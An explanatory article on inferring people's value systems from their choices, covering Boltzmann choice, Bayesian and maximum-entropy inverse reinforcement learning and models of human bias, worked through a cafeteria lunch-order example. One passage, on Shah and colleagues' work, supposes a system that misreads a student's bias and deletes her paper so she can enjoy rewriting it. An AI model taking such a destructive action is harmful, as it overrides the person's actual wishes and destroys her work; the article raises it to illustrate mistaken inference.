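# Inferring value systems from choices, and acting on the uncertainty that remains

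## Choices, values and the problem of getting from one to the other

Preference inference means working out what people care about from what they choose. Economists have done it since the 1930s, mostly to study how consumers respond to prices and policies. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down by hand. Inference is difficult because the same person, facing the same options, chooses differently depending on when and how the options come up, and because any record of choices fits more than one account of what the person values.

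Most of what follows can be explained with one small example. A woman eats lunch at a cafeteria that offers fruit or cake. She picks fruit on eight of the ten days when she orders the evening before, and on three of the ten days when she chooses at the counter. She then asks a software assistant to order the same thing for her every working day. What should the assistant conclude about what she wants?

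Ten days of each kind is a small sample. If the hour at which she chose made no difference, a gap this wide in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time. But even if she kept the same proportions for months and we could rule out chance, the question would be just as hard.

### The pattern outside the example

The figures are invented, but psychologists have measured the pattern. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. Each person chose in advance from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, and a week later the experimenters let them choose again. Between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit in advance switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on the times of day when they chose. At most 8% of those who had picked an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. By the counts in their table, fruit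 fell from about half of the advance choices to about one in six of the immediate ones.

The advance choices also varied with the setting, which is a reason not to treat them as the considered choices and the later ones as lapses. People who chose just after lunch, for a snack that would arrive just after lunch, picked fruit 74% of the time, compared with 22% of the time for people who chose in the late afternoon for a late-afternoon snack.

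Other experiments found smaller shifts. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) describes a Dutch study in which about half of the participants said they would take an apple or a banana, and 27% switched to a candy bar or a waffle when the snacks arrived a week later. The effect on whole lunches is modest. In *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* (2016), VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein had employees of the health-care company Humana order either before 10 a.m. or after 11 a.m. The early orders averaged 568 calories and the late ones 598, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Among 195 students, who ordered either before a class or straight after it with the food at hand, the averages were 890 and 999, a significant difference. Asking people would not have helped much, because 227 of the 261 employees who answered the question in an exit survey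 thought they ordered the same way at either time.

VanEpps and colleagues list several explanations, which support different answers for the standing order. People may give too much weight to immediate outcomes, in which case the choice at the counter is the error. Or a person who has just eaten may fail to imagine how hungry she will be at noon, in which case the early order is the one to distrust. Or choosing well in advance may bring out a more idealistic side of her, in which case it is unclear that either choice is an error. The experiment with students tested the hunger explanation and found no significant evidence that hunger mediated the effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

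### Terms

A *surface preference* is what a person chooses, rates or says they want on one occasion. A *value system* is what a person cares about across occasions, and how much they care about each thing. Hers might include health, the pleasure of cake and keeping to a plan. To use a value system in an algorithm, researchers write it as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Economists call this a "utility function". *Context* is any feature of the setting (wording, order, default, timing) that can change a choice without changing the options. She eats at noon no matter when she orders, so the time at which she orders counts as context.

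Two more terms come from machine learning. A person's *policy* is the full description of what they do in each situation; hers includes "fruit on 80% of evenings, fruit on 30% of visits to the counter". The *planner* is the process, biases included, that turns her reward function into that policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. An observer can see at most π, and needs some idea of p to infer R from it.

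A numerical example from Read and van Leeuwen illustrates the planner. A healthy snack brings 25 units of satisfaction immediately and 200 later, for a total of 225. An unhealthy one brings 100 immediately and 100 later, for a total of 200. If the planner halves the value of all later satisfaction, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 100 = 125 at the counter and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150, so the person chooses the unhealthy one. When she orders ahead, all of the satisfaction is in the future, so the planner halves both totals and she chooses the healthy snack, which is worth 112.5 against 100. The same reward function produces both surface preferences. This is a possible explanation of the lunch orders, but the orders alone don't show that it is the true one.

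### From choices to probabilities

An observer who cannot see the reward function can still hold probabilities over several candidates and revise them as choices come in. Bayes' rule governs the revision. The probability of a candidate after the choices is proportional to its probability before them, multiplied by how likely those choices would be if the candidate were true. For a candidate value system V and a set of choices C:

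P(V | C) = P(C | V) × P(V) / P(C)

Here P(V) is the starting probability, or prior, and P(C | V) is the chance that someone with value system V makes exactly these choices. P(C) is the sum of P(C | V) × P(V) over all candidate value systems, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. These results are the *posterior*, the candidates' probabilities after the observer has taken the choices into account.

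The rule needs a value for P(C | V), which means a model of how values turn into choices. The most common is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in reward. For two options:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Here d is the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes to choose the better option almost every time. At β = 1, she chooses the better option 73% of the time if its reward is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher and 95% if it is three. The rule is a simple planner that makes mistakes often when the options are close in reward and rarely when they are far apart. Only the product βd enters the formula, so we cannot tell from her choices between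 two options whether the difference in reward is large and she responds to it unreliably, or small and she responds to it reliably.

We can apply both rules to the lunch orders. Suppose the assistant starts with two candidates, each with a probability of one half. Under "health-first", fruit is worth one unit more than cake, and under "taste-first", cake is worth one unit more than fruit. With β set to 1, a health-first person picks fruit 73% of the time and a taste-first person 27%. Each fruit order therefore multiplies the odds on health-first by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each cake order divides them by the same amount. Eight fruit orders and two cake orders have the same net effect as six fruit orders, which brings the odds on health-first to about 400 to 1.

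| Orders | Fruit | Cake | βd that matches the share of fruit | Probability of health-first afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening before | 8 | 2 | +1.39 | 99.8% |
| At the counter | 3 | 7 | −0.85 | 1.8% |

The assistant would be almost certain that she puts health first if it saw only her evening orders, and nearly as certain of the reverse if it saw only her counter orders. The arithmetic in both rows is correct, but the choice model has no term for the hour at which she chooses, so the assistant mistakes any effect of the hour for evidence of how she values fruit and cake.

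The assistant could pool all twenty orders, or discount one of the two settings. It could conclude that she has two sets of values, or that she had no settled view until someone asked her. It could also ask her instead of placing the order. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree about what a choice reveals.

### Where the problem arises

Economists met this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed working from purchases because nobody can observe utility. A person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that they then never buy the second bundle when they can afford the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases passes a related test, some utility function accounts for all of them. The lunch orders fail the weak axiom because she picks fruit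 on some days and cake on others when both are on offer. Economists often respond to such inconsistency by letting utility vary at random from choice to choice and modeling how often each option is chosen instead of single decisions. The standard way to do this is the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit model.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns a policy that collects a lot of reward. The first inverse methods, which Armstrong and Mindermann credit to Ng and Russell in 2000 and to Abbeel and Ng in 2004, searched for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work assumes Boltzmann choice instead. Researchers infer rewards because a machine that only copies its demonstrator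 cannot outperform them, and does badly in environments where the demonstrator never acted.

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini face the problem of inferring values from choices when they train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which outputs people prefer. They show human raters two or more answers to the same request and have them rank the answers. They then adjust the network until the gaps between its scores fit the rankings, using the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The rankings reflect the surface preferences of many raters in one rather artificial context, but the chatbot goes on to serve other people in other contexts.

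### What a distribution over value systems can mean

Work in all these fields tends to produce a distribution over value systems, a phrase with three easily confused meanings.

The posterior in the lunch calculation expresses the assistant's uncertainty about which single value system a person has. Daniel Dewey proposed a machine built on this idea in 2011. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, the machine considers a pool of possible utility functions, gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and evaluates its actions by their expected value across the pool.

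A distribution can also describe variation within one person, who may want fruit on some days and cake on others. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) distinguishes people who randomise because they have no strict preference between the options from people whose choices vary because of mistakes, random changes in preference or fluctuating attention.

Finally, it can describe differences between people. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the logit model into a practical tool, explains in Access Magazine how varied tastes across a population produce choice probabilities even if no individual behaves randomly. As the cost of an option rises, people stop choosing it at different points, so the share who choose it changes predictably.

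Economists often switch between treating variation in choices as differences across a population and treating it as variability within one person, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out in a footnote. Aggregate data can be consistent with both. In one large office, half the staff might always take fruit and half always take cake, while in another every person takes each half the time. Both kitchens prepare the same lunches, and in both offices two orders drawn at random differ about half the time. *A Measure of Behavioral Heterogeneity* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2023) starts from the probability that two sampled people choose differently from a random menu, and splits it into variation within individuals and variation between them. In the first office all of the variation is between people, and in the second it is all within them. Separating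 the two requires repeated choices by the same person, which a kitchen's daily totals don't contain. Real data rarely fit either extreme, and *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that the unexplained part of choice varies between individuals, within them, and across times and places.

The lunch orders all come from one woman, so the assistant can rule out differences between people, but it still cannot tell whether its uncertainty comes from its own ignorance or from changes in what she values. Suppose the distribution puts 70% on a value system that ranks fruit first and 30% on one that ranks cake first. If those figures express the assistant's uncertainty about a woman with fixed values, asking her may be more useful than any order it could place today, because her answer would apply to every later day. If they describe how she herself varies, no amount of evidence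 will reduce the 30% to zero, and she is better off choosing on the day than having any standing order. If they describe ten colleagues, seven who want fruit and three who want cake, the assistant should place different orders for different people, and if the kitchen will take only one order for the whole table, somebody has to decide whose wishes to set aside.

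## The view that choices are noisy signs of one set of values

The simplest account of the lunch orders is that the woman has one value system and acts on it imperfectly. Either she prefers fruit or she prefers cake, and on some days she orders the other one by mistake. A single order is weak evidence of her preference, but mistakes are rarer than correct choices, so a long enough run of orders should reveal it. Most methods that engineers and economists use are based on this account.

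### Why noisy choices can be good evidence

Suppose she values fruit one unit above cake and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She orders fruit 73% of the time, so anyone who inferred her preference from a single lunch would be wrong 27% of the time. Over a month of 21 working days, however, the probability that she orders fruit more often than cake is about 99%.

She would also lose little through her mistakes. Her average loss on each occasion is the gap between the options multiplied by the chance that she picks the worse one. A wide gap makes a mistake more serious but also rarer, and with β = 1 the average loss never exceeds 0.28 units, however wide the gap. Her mistakes also help us measure how strongly she prefers fruit. If she ordered it every day, we would know that she prefers it but not by how much. If we know β, we can work out the gap from the share of days on which she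 orders cake.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule from a weaker assumption, that a person's choices fall short of the best available by some amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption. The Boltzmann rule is the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, so it adds the least to what we have assumed. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the rule when we know nothing else about a person's errors, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow it.

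The approach also works on a very large scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the economists Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, without asking the users how they weigh traffic against hills or scenery. The fitted model has 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%.

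Good predictions do not prove that a model contains people's real values, because a model can fit every observed choice with the wrong rewards and fail only when circumstances change. Field experiments are a harder test. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

So far we have compared two candidates, fruit-lovers and cake-lovers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked without such a shortlist. They started from a policy known to be optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it optimal. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal if nothing is better than anything else.

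To choose from this set, they looked for rewards that gave the observed policy the widest margin over its rivals, which rules out rewards of zero everywhere, and they preferred small rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they penalised the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes most rewards to zero, so that the rewards in a few states explain the behaviour.

Margin-based methods suit a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so there may be no reward function under which the demonstrations clearly beat every alternative. Any description of the options is also bound to leave out something the demonstrator cared about.

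### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the candidate sets of values and gave each one a probability. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, chance sends it back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. The agent may value the first state, or it may go there only because it can lead to one of the others. Its behaviour fits all three explanations, so they concluded that the answer has to be a probability distribution over the candidates.

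The calculation begins with a prior over reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Someone who knows nothing about the problem can treat all values between two limits as equally likely. If most states probably matter little, a prior that peaks at zero is better. For a task with a few goals and many unrewarding steps in between, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with one peak at low rewards and another at high ones.

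Next comes the likelihood, the probability of each observed action if a given reward function were the true one. An action can pay off later, so the Boltzmann rule here compares long-run values instead of immediate rewards. Suppose cake gives her 3 units of pleasure today and costs her 2 units in sluggishness tomorrow, and she counts a unit tomorrow as 0.9 of a unit today. The long-run value of cake is then 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. If fruit gives her 1.5 units and has no after-effects, it comes out 0.3 ahead, and with β = 1 she picks it 57% of the time. In general, with Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s:

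P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her in that state. We multiply the probabilities of the individual actions to get the probability of the whole record. This assumes that she is trying to collect as much reward as she can, not experimenting, and that her policy doesn't change over time.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, but with many states the denominator in the rule is very hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoid it with a sampling procedure called PolicyWalk, which only ever compares two reward functions, so that the denominator cancels:

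1. Start from a random reward function on a grid and work out the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random. If the current policy is no longer the best one, adjust it, which usually takes only a few steps.
3. Move to the neighbour if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a neighbour that is a third as probable gets a move one time in three.
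4. Repeat. In the long run, the time spent at each reward function is proportional to its posterior probability.

With a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps needed provably grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

The samples can guide action as well as describe uncertainty. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy that is best for the average of the reward functions also has the smallest expected loss across all of them. The single most probable reward function is often a poor summary, because the posterior tends to have several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir also show that the preference for small rewards in Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. Under that prior, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function.

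They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One had almost learned the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both agents, the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies based on them performed closer to the best policy. The second agent is more interesting because its errors are systematic. But its horizon was only slightly too short, so we can learn little from this test about people whose errors are large and consistently in one direction.

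### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) narrowed the set of rewards in another way, with a technique developed on noisy records of real driving. The method starts from the average features of a driver's routes, such as miles of motorway or sharp turns. Many distributions over routes match those averages. The method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no assumptions about the driver beyond the averages. This distribution has the Boltzmann form, with the reward of a route equal to a weighted sum of its features.

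To find the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess, computes what the routes would contain on average under that guess, and raises the weight of any feature that the driver's real routes contain more of. It stops when the averages match. The resulting weights are the ones that make the observed routes most probable, and in the standard case there is only one solution. The method therefore avoids the ambiguity by returning a single best fit, but finding out how many other value systems remain plausible still requires a posterior. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths in data on Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

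The maximum-entropy method can also disagree with the Bayesian version about how probable a route is. Suppose one road out of town leads straight to the airport, another forks into two, and all three routes are equally good. Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann rule at each junction, so each road out of town gets a probability of one half and each branch of the fork gets one quarter. The maximum-entropy method gives each complete route one third. Rawat and Rust consider the first result a bias because it gives routes with fewer forks a higher probability for no good reason. But a driver who decides at each junction might well behave that way.

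For the lunch orders, the only feature is whether she eats fruit, which she does in 55% of the twenty orders. The maximum-entropy distribution that matches this average gives her a 55% chance of choosing fruit each time, whether she chooses in the evening or at the counter. With β = 1, this makes fruit worth 0.2 units more than cake.

### One rule for many kinds of feedback

People reveal preferences in other ways than by choosing from a menu. They show a robot how to do something, push its arm aside or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as Boltzmann choices. To interpret a piece of behaviour, we need the set of options from which the person chose and a mapping, which they call a grounding, from each option to something the robot might do. The probability that the person picks option c is then

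P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The paths themselves |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The paths themselves |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
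| Stop signal | Switching off or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the rest of the planned path |

For example, suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and considers it equally likely that crossing is three units worse than standing still or one unit better. With β = 1, its owner would switch it off 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. If she switches it off, the probability that crossing is worse rises from 50% to 78%. If she does nothing, it falls to 6%.

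That last figure depends on her having watched the robot. If she was in another room, her silence is no evidence of what she wants, and the robot has badly misread it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Demonstrations are informative because the person implicitly rejects thousands of alternatives that nobody had to list, but an observer who is wrong about those alternatives may infer the wrong reward. Similarly, if the cafeteria has usually run out of fruit by noon, her cake orders are very weak evidence of what she likes.

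### The economists' version

Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning, dates from the 1980s. Economists use it to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, mostly to predict how people would respond to a policy change, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions, it gives the same choice probabilities as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

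The two fields explain the randomness differently. In the economists' models, the person always takes the option that is best for her at the time. Her choices look random because she knows things the observer cannot see, such as how hungry she is or what the cake looks like today. If these hidden influences have a particular bell-like distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Ramachandran and Amir's model treats the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust point out that this model is inconsistent, because it expects her to make mistakes today but calculates long-run values as if she will choose perfectly from tomorrow on.

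Her choices are the same under both explanations, but whether the assistant should place the standing order depends on which one is right. Suppose fruit is worth one unit more than cake on average, she picks it 73% of the time, and we set the average value of cake to zero. If the other 27% are mistakes, choosing for herself is worth 0.73 units a day to her and a standing order for fruit is worth 1, so the assistant should place it. If she picks cake on exactly the days when cake is better, choosing for herself is worth log(1 + e), or about 1.31 units, and the standing order is still worth 1, so the assistant should let her choose.

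Economists could also let the reward depend on the hour at which she orders. The model would then fit the orders well, but it would contain one value for fruit in the evening and another at the counter, with no reason to prefer either when placing the standing order. Rawat and Rust observe that people evidently do not optimise perfectly, since chess programs now beat every human, yet there is relatively little work in either field on inferring rewards from people who reason within limits.

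### People who are still learning

A person may choose badly because she has not yet found out what she likes. Her policy changes as she learns, which breaks the assumption that it stays the same. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees what a learner does but not the rewards she receives. What the observer can infer about the learner's preferences depends on how the learner learns.

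Suppose first that we know only that the learner's average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is the best option. Over the whole period, the observer's total shortfall is at most one unit larger than hers, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But the observer cannot find out how she values the other options. The proof uses a learner who chooses the same option every day. She might value only that option, or she might value every option equally. Her choices contain no mistakes in either case, so the observer can never tell which is true.

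The observer can do better if the learner follows the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones. Since she still sometimes chooses the worse options, the observer can infer how she values them from the logarithms of how often she chooses them. If her accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

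The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options she rarely picks. The observer must also know β, and can recover the rewards only up to a constant added to all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present proofs but no data from people, and they concede that the Boltzmann model describes limited human reasoning poorly, because following it exactly would require perfect estimates of the rewards.

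Learning probably doesn't explain the gap between her evening and counter orders, because it would make the share of fruit in her orders drift from week to week, regardless of the hour she ordered.

### All twenty lunches together

An assistant that takes the single-value view should pool all the orders, because on this view the hour affects neither what she wants nor how often she errs. Suppose it starts out thinking her chance of choosing fruit, in both settings, is equally likely to be 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. Under the Boltzmann rule, these values mean that she clearly prefers fruit, is indifferent, or leans towards cake.

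She ordered fruit eleven times and cake nine times. Under the first hypothesis, the probability of that exact record is 0.8¹¹ × 0.2⁹, or about 4.4 in 100 million. Under the other two, it is about 95.4 and 7.1 in 100 million. Dividing each probability by the sum of the three gives the last column of the table.

| Chance of fruit | Evening orders only | Counter orders only | All twenty orders |
|---|---|---|---|
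| 0.8 | 87% | under 1% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 30% | 89% |
| 0.3 | under 1% | 69% | 7% |

The assistant ends up 89% sure that she is indifferent, although she took fruit on 80% of evenings and 30% of visits to the counter. More data would not help, because after forty orders in the same proportions it would be 99% sure.

A defender of the view can reply that the assistant may be right. If she hardly cares which lunch she gets, even the hour could change her choice, and she would lose little by it. But the hour would need to have a remarkably strong effect. On the scale of the Boltzmann rule, moving from the counter to the evening shifts her choices by 2.2 units, about eleven times the 0.2 units by which the pooled orders favour fruit. Without knowing β, we cannot tell whether that shift is large compared with what she cares about.

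The assistant also never considered a hypothesis with two rates. If her chance of choosing fruit were 0.8 in the evening and 0.3 at the counter, her orders would be about 16 times as probable as they are under indifference. Some of that advantage comes from choosing the two rates to match the data, but even the best-fitting single rate, 55%, makes her orders 14 times less probable than the two rates do. The assistant could not have discovered this omission by applying Bayes' rule, which only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list.

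## The view that biases must be inferred along with values

An observer who allows only for random error will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. More data would not help, because errors in one direction add up over a long record instead of cancelling out as random errors do.

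Evans and colleagues propose treating the planner as unknown too. The observer lists possible biases alongside possible values and uses Bayes' rule to give each combination a probability.

### A temptation at the counter

For the lunch orders, the simplest bias to add is a temptation that acts only at the counter. Let t be its strength, on the same scale as βd:

P(fruit in the evening) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

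P(fruit at the counter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βd − t)))

With βd = 1.39 and t = 2.23, these formulas give 80% and 30%, which match the shares in her orders. The assistant concludes that she values fruit more than cake, but that temptation outweighs this preference when she chooses at the counter. If β is 1, a fruit lunch is worth 1.39 units more to her than a cake lunch. She gains 0.42 units a day on average when she chooses at the counter and 1.11 when she chooses the evening before. A standing order for fruit would give her all 1.39, so the assistant should place it.

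The exact fit is not evidence for this model, since two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two percentages. The conclusion that she values fruit depends entirely on our assumption that the bias acts at the counter. If t can take any value, we can use the counter orders only to estimate t, and must infer what she values from the ten evening orders alone. An assistant that began by treating every evening rate as equally likely would now be 97% sure that she prefers fruit. But a bias that acts in the evening would fit the orders just as well and imply that she prefers cake. We therefore need a reason from outside these twenty orders to place the bias at the counter.

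### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues looked for such reasons in the details of what people do. The people in their model can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward n days away by 1 + kn, where k measures impatience. This can reverse a preference as the moment of choice approaches, like the halving of later satisfaction in Read and van Leeuwen's snack example. Someone with k = 1 prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. A "naive" discounter does not foresee that she will change her mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

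In their example, people walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Beth avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café.

Each candidate explanation specifies what the walker believes, how much she values each restaurant, whether she is a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter or neither, how impatient she is and how random her choices are. The Boltzmann rule, applied to discounted values, gives the probability of a route under each explanation, and Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a joint posterior over the explanations. Alice's route implies that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must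 value the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set off for it, but not much more, because she gave in. Beth may be a sophisticated discounter, but if her route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw the walker go to the café twice and then take Alice's route or Beth's. They rated four explanations, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, 71 people who knew nothing about the walker's past or beliefs wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the model's top three. Both the judges and the model ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better,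 above temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains the routes only if the values of the two places fall within a narrow range.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the walker eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after Beth's detour. The model gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 judges (54%) said that she did. That is close enough to an even split to be chance. Still, it is hard to reconcile with people simply counting choices, because nearly all of them would then have said that she preferred doughnuts. A more serious limitation is that the walkers were invented, so nobody could check whether the model or the judges interpreted them correctly. Agreement between the two is evidence only that the model interprets behaviour as people do.

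Similar evidence might help with the lunch orders. If she orders ahead to stay away from the counter, she resembles Beth, and we have a reason to place the bias at the counter. But she may order ahead only because it saves time.

### Learning the planner from data

Anyone who builds a bias into a model has to guess which one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. She underestimated the work. If the model instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. A system that acted on this inference might delete her paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

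Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Data alone are not enough, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Even then, behaviour does not determine the person's rewards, because someone who maximises one reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite. They therefore tried adding a further assumption, either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks, or that the observer knows none of the rewards but the person plans nearly optimally.

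Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. When they knew the rewards behind 7,000 of a demonstrator's policies, they trained the network to reproduce those policies. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 other policies until its output matched them. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

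They tested both methods on twelve simulated demonstrators: a perfect planner, five with different biases, and a version of each of these six that also made random errors. The score was the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, the methods that learned the planner scored 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% with none. The same network scored 79.7% when they trained it to assume Boltzmann choice and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect planning. Without its initial training, the version with no known rewards fell to 2.6%.

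Averaging the results by type of demonstrator helps to explain why the gains were modest:

| Planner used for the inference | Biased, no random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned network, no known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned network, some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
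| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 95% | 48% | 72% |

The last row replaces the network with a standard planning calculation. This calculation wrongly assumes that the demonstrator has no bias, but it does better than the networks that learned the bias when the demonstrator makes no random errors. A network only approximates planning, and in these cases the approximation reduced performance more than ignoring the bias did. The exact calculation does very badly with most of the demonstrators who make random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in known ones. They also conceded that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine their first assumption.

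An observer who knows the rewards may still be unable to find the bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who differed in how readily they overlooked certain objects on the road. They tried to recover these tendencies from 125 drives by each driver, with the rewards known. The tendency to overlook traffic cones was easier to recover than the tendency to overlook parked cars, even though the penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times as large. Drivers in this model pay more attention to objects that matter more, so most of them noticed the parked cars whatever their bias.

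Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from two computer tasks, one in which 52 participants crossed a road on foot and one in which 47 overtook cars on a highway. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners that shared one reward function but added up its rewards over different numbers of steps. Another network then estimated how much weight each planner should have in each situation. In episodes held out from training, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9% to 64.7% in the first task and from 62.9% to 71.8% in the second. The inferred rewards, however, were consistent with those from the standard method, so the change improved the description of how people plan without much changing the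 account of what they want.

### Why a known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person's values can be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows the bias. Suppose two women never make random errors, and one values fruit one unit more than cake while the other values it five units more. Without temptation, both order fruit every day, and we cannot tell them apart. If a temptation at the counter adds 2.23 units to cake's appeal for both, the first woman switches to cake and the second still orders fruit, so an observer who knows about the temptation can tell that the second has the stronger preference for fruit.

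Chan and colleagues measure how informative a planner is by the mutual information between the reward function R and the policy π:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

Here H(R) is the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the reward function before seeing the policy, and H(R | π) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. They prove that in some problems perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while the behaviour of some irrational planner reveals it completely. In certain choices between two options, the random mistakes of Boltzmann choice are enough to reveal it.

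They also simulated eight departures from rational planning in 20 small random problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. At some strength of the bias, seven of the eight, including optimism and short-sightedness, were more informative about the reward function than rational behaviour was. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

A driving simulation illustrates the reason. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she overtook by going off the road if she cared enough about speed and merged if she did not. Watching her in the three-step case removed about half of the observer's uncertainty, equivalent to narrowing four equally likely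 candidates to two.

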